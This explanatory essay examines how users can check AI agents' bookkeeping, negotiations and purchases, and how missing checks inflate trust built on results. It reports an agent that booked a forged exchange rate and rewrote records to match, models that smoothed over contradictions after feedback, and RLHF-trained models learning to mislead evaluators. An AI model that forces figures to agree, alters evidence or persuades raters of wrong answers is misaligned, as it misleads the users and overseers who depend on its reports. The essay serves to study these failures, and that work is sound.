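A user can avoid totals that don't match the entries by having accounting software calculate them and ignoring any total in the agent's summary. But a balance sheet that follows from the entries can still be wrong. Grok 4.3's balance sheets were fairly consistent with its entries, but it had written only 40% of the entries it should have.

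Some of the document sets contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose total didn't match its lines. The right answer was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. The models detected that something was wrong in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80%) and correctly identified the problem in 994 (72%).

The researchers then gave models feedback from a program that showed how far each section of the reported balance sheet was from the one the model's entries produced. Each model had one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points for the three models tested. But Claude Haiku 4.5 became worse at identifying contradictions by 52 points, and Qwen 3 235B by 17. Gemini 3 Flash fell by 13 points, which could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed models to make the figures agree when they should have reported that the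 documents didn't agree. A user who replies "the totals are still £700 apart, please fix it" may have the same effect.

Their documents were cleaner than real ones, and most of the six models were smaller or older than those in Benchek and colleagues' test. So the effects may not be the same size in the best current agents.

### How auditors handle the problem

Auditors have always had to assume that someone might have made the totals agree despite wrong entries, so they get some of their evidence from outside the company. To check how much a customer owes, an auditor can write to the customer and ask them to reply directly to the auditor. The reply is useful because nobody who kept the books was involved in producing it.

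Auditors also compare entries with documents. Looking for the invoice or receipt behind each entry can expose an invented transaction, like the shop's £700 expense. It would not reveal the unpaid electricity bill, just as checking every claim in a research report would not reveal what the report left out. Auditors can find such omissions by starting from the documents and looking for the matching entries.

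This works only if the documents are genuine. The accounting department at HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, hid hundreds of thousands of fraudulent transactions, partly with falsified documents, according to OpenStax's *Describe Fraud in Financial Statements and Sarbanes-Oxley Act Requirements*.

An agent with permission to edit files can make false entries reconcile without any intent to defraud. In an experiment in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a forged email claimed that a company had wrongly booked a currency exchange at 1.0850 instead of 1.0650. The signed agreement supported the original rate. An agent running on a model called Hy3 rejected the email and left the books alone. But the software running the agent was set to continue until the reconciliation was complete, and it did not let the agent stop there. The agent then booked the exchange again at the false rate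 and rewrote the supporting records to match. On an exchange of €100,000, the difference would be $2,000. Anyone who later compared the entry with those records would find that they agreed.

Auditors also look harder at large or unusual entries. Thrift (2026) explains in *AuditCopilot*, a blog post about using AI to detect fraud, that audits of American public companies must test for such entries. Typical tests flag entries made after midnight or for round amounts. The midnight test is less useful for checking an agent, which may work at any hour, but a round £700 with no supplier's name would still stand out.

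Even with all this, auditors often miss errors, as *AuditBench* (2025) notes.

### What the shop owner can copy

Outside evidence is the easiest for the owner to get. The owner can download the bank statement in a few minutes instead of relying on a copy that the agent has saved or summarised. The supplier can send a statement of the shop's account, which would show the £640 overpayment as money owed to the shop. The owner cannot make a customer or supplier reply, but most have no reason to refuse.

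The bank's list of transactions is also a good way to catch omissions. A co-founder of a British company developing AI bookkeeping software routinely does this kind of check. They wrote on Hacker News that an agent fetches the company's invoices each month, usually the right ones, and that they still verify everything by hand afterwards. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that a missing transaction is easy to notice when the list comes from outside.

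Tracing entries to documents is practical for a small shop. The owner can check a few entries against their invoices, then pick a few invoices from the email inbox and look for their entries. The agent's own citations are a poor substitute for this check. In the FinBalance tests, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount, and telling it to cite more carefully made almost no difference. The owner should also keep the original documents where the agent can read them but not change them.

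Sorting the entries to find unusual ones takes even less time. The owner can look at the largest entries and any with a vague label, a round amount, or a date on the last day of the month. In the March books, this turns up the £700 expense straight away.

The owner can also ask the agent not to close gaps it can't explain. A test task in *OfficeTown* (2026) offers a model for this request. It requires the agent to reconcile customer deposits, card payments and supplier credits, explain any remaining differences, state what evidence someone would need before making an adjustment, and leave the original files unchanged. A report that ends with "£700 unexplained" looks less finished than one that balances, but it would have led the owner to the second supplier payment.

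Deciding whether an entry is in the right account is harder to copy, because it takes knowledge of both the business and the accounting rules. The owner knows the business, and would recognise the £300 as their own savings on reading through the list of sales. They might do this better than an accountant who had never heard of the transfer. The law firm's $23,500 also takes knowledge of the accounting rules. Someone had to know that a cost the firm can recover from a client counts as an asset, and then find the document that said the firm could recover it.

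## Negotiations and purchases: results with no visible alternative

A shop owner can check the shop's accounts against a bank statement because the bank recorded what happened. When an agent negotiates a sale, the user can confirm the price just as easily. The user will also want to know whether another agent would have got a better price, but there is no record of what that agent would have negotiated.

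Suppose Maya asks an agent to sell her used bicycle for no less than £40. That is her reservation price, the worst price a party would accept. The buyer, Tom, has a reservation price of £90. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no sale, so they are bargaining over £50. The agent sells the bicycle for £55.

Maya can see that the money arrived and that the price is above her limit. She can't see Tom's limit, and he has no reason to tell her. She therefore doesn't know that her agent secured £15 of the £50 between their limits and left him the other £35.

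Even if Maya knew Tom's limit, she couldn't fully judge the price. She would also need to know what price another agent, or she herself, would have reached with Tom on the same day. A tougher agent might have got £75, or might have annoyed Tom so much that he bought a different bicycle. Maya can't find out by trying again, because the bicycle is sold. The agent's negotiation is therefore a credence good, a service whose quality she can't judge even after receiving it.

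A failed negotiation is just as hard to judge. If the bicycle doesn't sell, Tom's limit may have been below £40, or the agent may have held out for too much.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran the same market four times at once, which allowed a comparison that users normally can't make. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Everyone had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

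In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Anthropic kept this difference secret until the end. Only one market, in which every agent ran on Opus, led to real exchanges, and agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

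Every market offered the same goods, so Anthropic could compare an item's price across markets. On average, a seller with an Opus agent received $2.68 more for the same item than a seller with a Haiku agent, and a buyer with an Opus agent paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

The same seller sold one of the items, a broken folding bicycle, to the same buyer for $65 through an Opus agent and for $38 through a Haiku agent. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent had advertised that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. A buyer who saw only this exchange might be pleased with the $10 discount. The two prices could also differ by chance, so the averages are better evidence of what the stronger model was worth.

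Participants couldn't make up for a weaker agent by asking it to bargain harder. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent didn't pay less. Anthropic notes some tension between these results and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

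### Did participants notice?

After the trading, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

Participants also saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the four sets of results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. These participants showed no clear preference for the stronger model's results, even though they could compare the alternatives, which real users never can.

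The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that people with weaker agents had no idea they were losing out. The survey supports a weaker claim because, with only 28 people, it could easily have missed a real preference. If two in three people truly preferred the Opus results, a group this size would show a statistically significant majority less than 40% of the time.

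People may also have noticed the price difference and not cared much. They ranked whole sets of purchases and sales, and someone who got a snowboard they wanted might overlook a few dollars. Both $38 and $65 can seem fair for a broken bicycle. Anthropic designed the experiment to compare models, not to test whether people can detect a weak agent, so the survey is only indirect evidence on that question.

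The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap goods with their colleagues, and people may check prices more carefully when buying something expensive, such as a car. Anthropic was also testing its own models and had an interest in finding that the stronger one was worth using. Its price estimates may be too high if the Opus agents found better trading opportunities as well as bargaining better.

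One mistake was easy to spot. An agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned.

In another experiment, people also preferred an option that didn't produce the best results. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played one game with an AI advisor that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the players' own proposals, and one with a delegate that could act for them. The researchers had set the value of every chip, so they could calculate the largest total gain a group could make. More participants preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. Participants may have liked staying in control. The evidence that individuals gained by delegating was weaker.

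### What a bad negotiation looks like from outside

Some bargaining failures are visible in the final price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents running on nine models negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew its budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each pair negotiated each product at five budgets, from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale.

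| What went wrong for the buyer | What the experiment found | Could the buyer tell from the price? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went over budget | In 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model | Yes, by comparing it with the budget |
| The agent paid more than the retail price | Mostly when the budget was high, and not with the strongest models | Yes, by looking up the retail price |
| The agent settled early because the budget was generous | Discounts were up to about 9 percentage points smaller with high budgets | No |
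| The agent was weaker than the seller's | The buyer paid 1.1% to 2.1% more | No |

Part of the difference in discounts is automatic, because an agent with a budget below the retail price can't buy without a discount. But the researchers also saw agents with ample budgets accept a price as soon as they could afford it. Some told the seller their budget early, and the seller then asked for that amount, even when it was more than the retail price.

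Sellers lost more than buyers from having a weaker agent, earning 7% to 14% less than when both sides used the same strong model. These figures come from 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of models the researchers compared. The weaker models are now well out of date.

Users can't easily work out which agent is stronger. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested six sizes of one model family and found that larger models got better deals. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between model size and negotiating results.

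The percentage of negotiations that end in a deal is also a poor guide to how well an agent did for its user. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents in simulated supply-chain bargaining captured most of the available gains, but the split depended on which company's model was negotiating. Two agents could both close nearly every deal while one regularly left its user with the smaller share.

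### The price of one sentence

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured what it costs users when an agent reveals their reservation price, using 1,764 scenarios such as refund disputes, medical bills and private sales. Because a fixed program decided the other party's offers, Liu could replay a negotiation with one sentence changed and see exactly what that sentence cost, which is impossible with a human buyer.

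Liu scored each agreement by how much of the possible gain the agent secured:

score = (value of the deal − reservation price) ÷ (best value a faithful agent could reach − reservation price)

Suppose the best price a faithful agent could reach in Maya's case was £80. A sale at £68 would then score (68 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.70. A simple rule-following agent that kept its user's limit private averaged the same score. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the average fell to zero, because the other party offered exactly the limit and refused to improve on it.

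Liu's program exploited a disclosed reservation price more aggressively than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to use such information, so the cost in a real negotiation would usually be smaller. But disclosure was common among the 17 models Liu tested, occurring in 2% to 80% of negotiations depending on the model. Across all models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty to the user, such as keeping information confidential or asking before accepting an offer. Liu tested only models with public weights, and turned off or limited their reasoning, so leading commercial agents may do better.

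Maya couldn't tell from the price alone whether her agent had disclosed her limit. If the agent sold the bicycle for exactly £40, she might suspect that it had, but she might also think £40 was the most anyone would pay. She would need to read the messages between the two agents to find out.

### Purchases without haggling

Most purchases involve no negotiation, but the agent still has to choose among products and sellers, and the buyer usually sees only its choice.

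An agent's choice can depend on where a product appears on the page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and labels at random. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the last two. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

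When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. The buyer would receive the right product and wouldn't know that an identical one cost less.

Sellers can influence the choice too. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed agents two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence of marketing to one of them. They raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. That increase shows how much the sentence was worth to the seller.

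For GPT-4o, a claim that a pair of headphones was a bestseller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation by "audio experts" offset a 19.8% higher price. For Claude Sonnet, the same two claims each offset less than 2%. Adding "Only a few left in stock" offset at most 2% for any of the six models the researchers compared.

A buyer might reasonably pay extra for a popular product, so the premium isn't always wasted. But nobody asks the buyer whether the popularity is worth $17, and the receipt shows only the total. The experiment used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, and the percentages shifted when the researchers reworded the instructions.

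In a real market, the agent also has to decide when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The researchers knew every menu and price, so they could calculate the best possible purchase for each customer.

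When a perfect search gave agents the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the ideal result. They did worse with ordinary search results, and worse still with longer lists. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

In a separate test, agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues think the agents took the first acceptable offer without comparing it with the others. This does no harm if every offer is equally good, but an agent that stops early will miss any cheaper offer that comes later, and customers who got the dish and outdoor table they wanted would have little reason to complain.

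All three experiments used simulated shops and older models, so their numbers may not apply to current agents. Such findings can go out of date quickly. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

### Substitutes for the missing comparison

**Posted prices** are the easiest benchmark to use. A buyer can look up the retail price of new headphones and see whether the agent paid more. A posted price is less useful for judging a discount, because the size of the discount may depend mainly on the other side of the negotiation. In the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, a buyer's agent running on DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1% off the retail price from a seller's agent running on the same model, and 17.4% off from one running on GPT-3.5. A buyer who got 6.1% off would see a saving but could not tell from the retail price whether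 a larger discount was possible.

Maya's bicycle has no retail price. She can look up similar bicycles on a classified site, but the site shows asking prices, and sellers often accept less. Each bicycle's condition also affects its price, and photographs may not show it well.

Users can get closer to the missing comparison by running agents in parallel. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to collect and compare many quotes at once, because each extra request takes them little effort. Someone who needs a boiler repaired could have one agent ask five firms for quotes and a second agent, running on a different model, ask five more. The user could then accept any of these offers.

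This works best when many sellers offer much the same thing. If two of a buyer's agents bid for the same used bicycle, they may push up the price. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing bidders raised the price to $65. Maya has a similar problem as a seller. She can collect several offers for her bicycle, but she can't sell it twice to see which agent does better. Anthropic could make that comparison only because three of the four markets in Project Deal were not real.

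Repeating a sale once or twice is a weak test because luck affects the price. Anthropic compared 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, and found that Opus got $3.64 more on average. The reported statistics imply that the difference for a single item was typically about $9 above or below that average. One person would need to sell about 50 items through both models to have a good chance of detecting the advantage.

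A marketplace that handles thousands of sales can average out the luck in individual sales. It could tell someone selling a bicycle what similar bicycles sold for, and whether people who used the same agent tended to get less. But if people with expensive bicycles also pay for better agents, those agents will seem better at selling than they are. Anthropic avoided this problem by assigning models at random and comparing prices for the same item, but an ordinary marketplace would have to correct for differences between sellers and their goods.

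Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing how each shopping agent responds to price, ratings and position on the page. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to evaluate agents using benchmarks, word of mouth and agents that test other agents. Word of mouth is the weakest of these for judging prices, because people can only warn each other about a bad deal if they know they got one.

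Even a good average price can't show how well an agent did in a single sale. If similar bicycles usually sell for £70, Maya may have got only £55 because her agent was poor, Tom bargained hard, or the frame was scratched.

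## How missing checks distort trust built on results

Maya can't tell whether £55 was a good price for her bicycle, but she may still trust her agent because it has sold six things for her, every buyer has paid, and she hasn't noticed any problems. This is outcome-based trust, which rests on an agent's past results. People come to trust plumbers and hairdressers in much the same way. But Maya's record of her agent's results includes only the failures she noticed. If one of the six buyers would have paid twice the price, she doesn't know it.

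### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. Drawing on earlier work, it describes three grounds for trust. Performance is what a system does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

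A shop owner might trust a human bookkeeper on all three grounds. The bookkeeper's accounts last year contained no mistakes, she compares every entry with the bank statement, and she works only for the shop.

Trust built on results is based only on performance, and Lee and See note that trust with a single basis can be fragile. Performance is also the basis that depends most on feedback. A business owner can ask a bookkeeper about her methods before hiring her, but can learn how well she works only by finding out whether the accounts were right.

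Much of the research Lee and See reviewed concerned factories, cockpits and cars, where people often get feedback on a system's performance without looking for it. An operator who lets a controller run a pump will normally see on a gauge if something is wrong. Lee and See describe trust and use as a loop. People who don't trust a system don't use it, so they learn little about it, and in most cases they have to rely on a system before their trust can grow. But users who can't check an agent's results also learn little by relying on it.

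Users could judge agents by their process instead, since many agents log what they do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed a record of the agent's actions, but only four clearly showed a check independent of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that did the work may also explain and validate it. The sample favoured technically detailed documents, and companies may have checks they don't publish, so these counts show what outsiders can learn, not how common such checks are.

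### The same record from different agents

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p. The user catches a share c of its errors, which is the detection rate, and counts every other result as a success. A share 1 − p of all tasks goes wrong, and the user notices (1 − p) × c of them. So

success rate in the record = 1 − (1 − p) × c

| Agent's true success rate | Errors the user catches | Success rate in the record | Accepted results that are right |
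|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | All | 95% | 100% |
| 80% | A quarter | 95% | 84% |
| 50% | One in ten | 95% | 53% |
| Any | None | 100% | Same as the true success rate |

In 100 tasks, the agent in the first row makes five mistakes and the user finds them all. The agent in the second row makes 20, but the user finds only five, and the other 15 stay in the accounts or the report. Both records show five mistakes. A record depends on the agent's skill and on the share of its errors the user misses, both of which are unknown, so a user who catches no errors sees a perfect record for every agent.

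A user who knew what share of an agent's failures they catch could estimate the true number by dividing the failures they recorded by that share. In the DeepFact study, specialists who checked claims in their own fields caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. If they found errors in 5% of an agent's claims, the true rate would be roughly 7% to 9%. Most users have never had their checking tested, so they don't know what share they catch.

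Missing checks also distort comparisons between kinds of work. Suppose an agent writes correct programs 90% of the time, and the user catches 90% of the faulty ones. The user's record would show a 91% success rate. If the same agent's market research is right 70% of the time, but the user catches 10% of the errors, the record would show 97%. The user would conclude that the agent is better at research than at programming, and might delegate more research.

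The formula assumes that users never reject a correct result, but they sometimes do. Someone who rejects one correct result in twenty would record a success rate of about 90% for the agent in the first row. A record can therefore make an agent look worse than it is, especially when the user has misunderstood the task.

### How trust changes the record

Users may also catch a smaller share of errors as their trust grows, because checking seems less worthwhile when errors seem rare. If the agent is right 80% of the time, a new user who catches half of its errors sees a success rate of 90%. Encouraged, the user checks less carefully and catches only a quarter of the errors, so the observed success rate rises to 95%. When the user catches one error in ten, it reaches 98%. The agent still makes 20 mistakes in every 100 tasks, but the user sees steady improvement, which seems to justify even less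 checking.

Nobody appears to have followed agent users long enough to show this whole cycle. Chiatti and colleagues' study of students and videos fits part of it, because participants became more willing to delegate from one video to the next even after the researchers adjusted for trust.

The cycle can also lower trust. A user who finds a serious error early may check everything afterwards, so the record will get worse even though the agent hasn't changed. If the user stops using the agent, they won't find out whether a later version is better.

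### What a clean record can rule out

Even when a user checks every result perfectly, a run of successes can be luck. An agent that fails on 3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 100 in a row, so after 100 straight successes, a user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. At the same confidence level, the upper limit after n straight successes is about 3 ÷ n, which is 6% after 50 tasks, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

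This matters most when failures are rare and expensive. Suppose an agent pays a household's bills, saving the user £5 worth of time per payment. One payment in 200 goes to a fraudster, and the user loses £5,000. The average loss is £25 per payment, five times the value of the time saved. But after 50 payments, 78% of users will have seen no failures. Each of them has saved £250 worth of time and has good reason to recommend the agent.

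Missed errors weaken the bound further. If the user catches only a share c of the errors, n apparent successes bound the failure rate at about 3 ÷ (n × c), and if the user catches none, they don't limit it at all. For example, if the user catches 25% of errors, 100 apparent successes rule out only failure rates above 12%.

The calculation also assumes that the agent and the tasks stay the same. An update can change how an agent behaves, as one changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's shopping choices. Strictly speaking, the user should then start counting again, and a household that delegates a few tasks a week may not reach 300 before the next update.

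### When experience teaches

Psychologists have studied a similar question about people, asking when long experience makes someone's judgement reliable. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions. The situation has to be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the person needs a chance to learn those signs through practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters can meet both, but people who pick individual shares fail the first because little reliably predicts a share's price.

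Agent users often don't get the feedback they need to learn where an agent fails. An agent may misread the same kind of invoice every month, but a user who never finds out which entries were wrong can't learn the pattern.

Hogarth (2001), in *Educating Intuition*, calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and "wicked" if its feedback misleads. One of his examples is a physician in the early twentieth century who predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He was usually right because he didn't wash his hands and passed the disease from one patient to the next.

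An agent's track record can mislead similarly when the agent affects the evidence, as when the accounting agent rewrote the supporting records to match its false exchange rate. Track records are much more reliable for booking flights, because travellers find out by the end of the trip whether their reservations existed.

Sometimes the most informative feedback never exists. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) point out that a college can't observe how a student it rejected would have done. Similarly, Maya can't observe the sale a different agent would have made.

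Even when people find out how a system performed, they may learn little from it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for AI systems. Over ten rounds, participants made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could delegate each one to an AI system from a pool of ten. Some were "lemons", the economists' term for goods with defects that buyers can't see before they buy.

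Participants who received no information about quality delegated too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when they were common. Participants improved only slightly over the rounds. The experiment represents a market so large that buyers learn almost nothing about the next system from a bad experience with one, so people who use the same agent repeatedly may learn faster.

Telling participants each system's accuracy, a figure that didn't come from their own record, helped them avoid low-quality systems, but they didn't delegate more often overall. Even when they were told everything about quality, participants trusted the systems too little. They gave only about 58% of the decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating every decision.

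### Agreement, fluency and satisfaction

People who get no feedback still judge how good a system is, partly by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin asked people recruited online to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. Each person made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and then gave a final answer.

Most people feel sure of their answers to the first 20 cases, though they are sometimes wrong. Depending on the group, the model's predictions matched the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. Nobody learned which predictions were correct. In the last ten cases, how far people followed the model depended on how often it had agreed with them earlier.

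In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Participants then relied on the model mostly according to this figure, even though they still didn't know which individual predictions had been right. Their earlier agreement with the model no longer made much difference.

A user's agreement with a model is a reasonable guide to the model's accuracy when the user is usually right, but it can be badly misleading when the user is confidently wrong. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, will agree with them on only 59% of questions. A model that shares all their mistakes will agree every time but be right on only 60%, so someone who trusts agreement will choose the less accurate model.

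The experiment used simple predictions and predates today's agents. But people who delegate a whole task to an agent may also already have an opinion about the conclusion. A charity that already wants heat pumps may accept a report that recommends them and look for mistakes in one that recommends gas boilers. The charity's record of how well agents perform would then partly measure how often they agree with it.

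Users who can't check a result may also judge it by its style. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. A confident report with a link after every number is pleasant to read even if the links don't support its claims.

Satisfaction with an agent is also easy to mistake for evidence of success. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files and send emails. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students rated the success of the results at an average of 4.80 for finding a tuition deadline in a folder of documents and 4.70 for recommending one of three internship offers. The deadline was stated in a document, but nobody could know how any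 of the internships would have turned out. The researchers report no separate measure of whether the results were right.

Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal rated deals made by the stronger and weaker models as almost equally fair, although the stronger model got better prices.

The students judged the agent's process as well as its performance, in Lee and See's terms. Average trust was 3.10 when the agent emailed a professor, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other four tasks. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 were concerned that the agent had sent it without asking them to confirm. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret".

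Participants could only judge the behaviour they saw. Eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them, and a user who never opened the folder wouldn't have known. The sample was small, and sessions of about 45 minutes are too short to show how trust develops over months.

### Training on approval

AI developers also use people's judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

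If raters never reject correct answers, the share of answers they approve is 1 − (1 − p) × c, where p is the share that are correct and c is the share of wrong answers the raters catch. This is the same formula as for a user's record. Training can therefore raise approval by making answers correct more often or by making wrong ones harder to spot, and raters who can't tell the difference reward both equally.

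Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run tests. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked.

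| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers caught before | Wrong answers caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. The evaluators put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. Some of the trained models' wrong programs passed every test the student evaluators wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained models typically failed the first test. The trained models also argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

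Developers often catch a badly trained model by reading some of its output, but Wen and colleagues point out that errors of this kind can fool developers too.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. They examined the code and found that training had cut the stories off after a few hundred words, which they estimate made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model received the question and the argument but no part of the story. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

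Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, full stories and a reward model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still didn't see the original pattern of the reward rising while accuracy fell.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment. The training had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, says it would be somewhat surprising if such flaws explained most of the effect in that experiment. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say it has already happened in commercial systems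 trained on users' feedback.

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, the original researchers say that widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts. They also say that a reward model that can't see the story stands in for people who have no time to check a long source.

Both sides' findings fit the formula. In the original experiment, the model usually couldn't be right because it hadn't seen enough of the story, and the reward model couldn't tell whether it was right. The only way to earn approval was to argue persuasively. When both models had the full story, being right became an effective way to earn approval. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence that standard training makes models misleading, and better evidence of what happens when the model can't do the task and the rater can't check it. A user who rates a research report without opening its sources is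 in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the story.

### Does the record correct itself?

The distortion may be smaller in practice than the formula implies, for three reasons. Errors often surface later, many users pool what they find, and users can still learn from a weak signal over many trials. How much each of these reduces the distortion depends on which of the four questions the user is asking.

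| Question | Errors surface later | Users pool evidence | A weak signal over many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it done? | Nearly always, and soon | Works well | Rarely needed, as the signal is strong |
| Does it meet what was asked? | Usually, when somebody uses the result | Works well | Works |
| Is it correct beyond what was asked? | Sometimes, often with no clear link to the agent | Works if some users are experts and report what they find | Works slowly, and can mislead |
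| Is it as good as what else could have been had? | Almost never | Works only if somebody compares similar cases | Hardly works |

Users find some errors only months later. A shop owner who overlooks a double payment in March may learn about it in July from the supplier's statement. If the share of errors the owner has found rises from 25% to 60% over several months, the apparent accuracy of an agent that is right 80% of the time falls from 95% to 88%. The new figure is closer to the true 80%, but the owner has already spent those months delegating work to an agent that seemed right 95% of the time.

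The owner also has to connect the error with the agent and correct the record. If someone breaks in through a faulty login page that an agent wrote, the owner may blame the attacker and never learn about the fault. Other errors cause no later event. If a report overlooks a trial of heat pumps, the charity may blame its high bills on a cold winter.

Pooling evidence from many users is most useful against rare failures. If 1,000 households each use the same bill-paying agent for 50 payments, a failure rate of one in 200 will produce about 250 failures, enough for a clear warning even though most households have had no trouble. Similarly, if an agent gives many shops the same faulty login page, a security specialist who finds the flaw in one can warn the rest.

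Pooling users' records doesn't help when users miss the same errors. If 10,000 users each check one result from the 80% agent and together catch a quarter of its errors, their combined record will show a success rate within about half a point of 95%. That figure is much more precise than one user's record, but just as biased. Star ratings have this problem because they pool users' satisfaction.

Sellers like Maya don't know of any bad deals to report, so pooling helps with the fourth question only when somebody compares similar sales, as a marketplace could.

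Over many tasks, users can still learn which agent is more reliable if they catch some errors and catch them at the same rate for each agent. If they catch 25% of errors, an agent that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 97.5% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 95% of the time. Both figures are too high, but the better agent still ranks first.

Imperfect checking means the user needs far more trials to compare agents. With perfect checking, about 200 tasks per agent would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With a detection rate of 25%, it takes about 900 per agent. A large company may have that many similar tasks, but a household won't.

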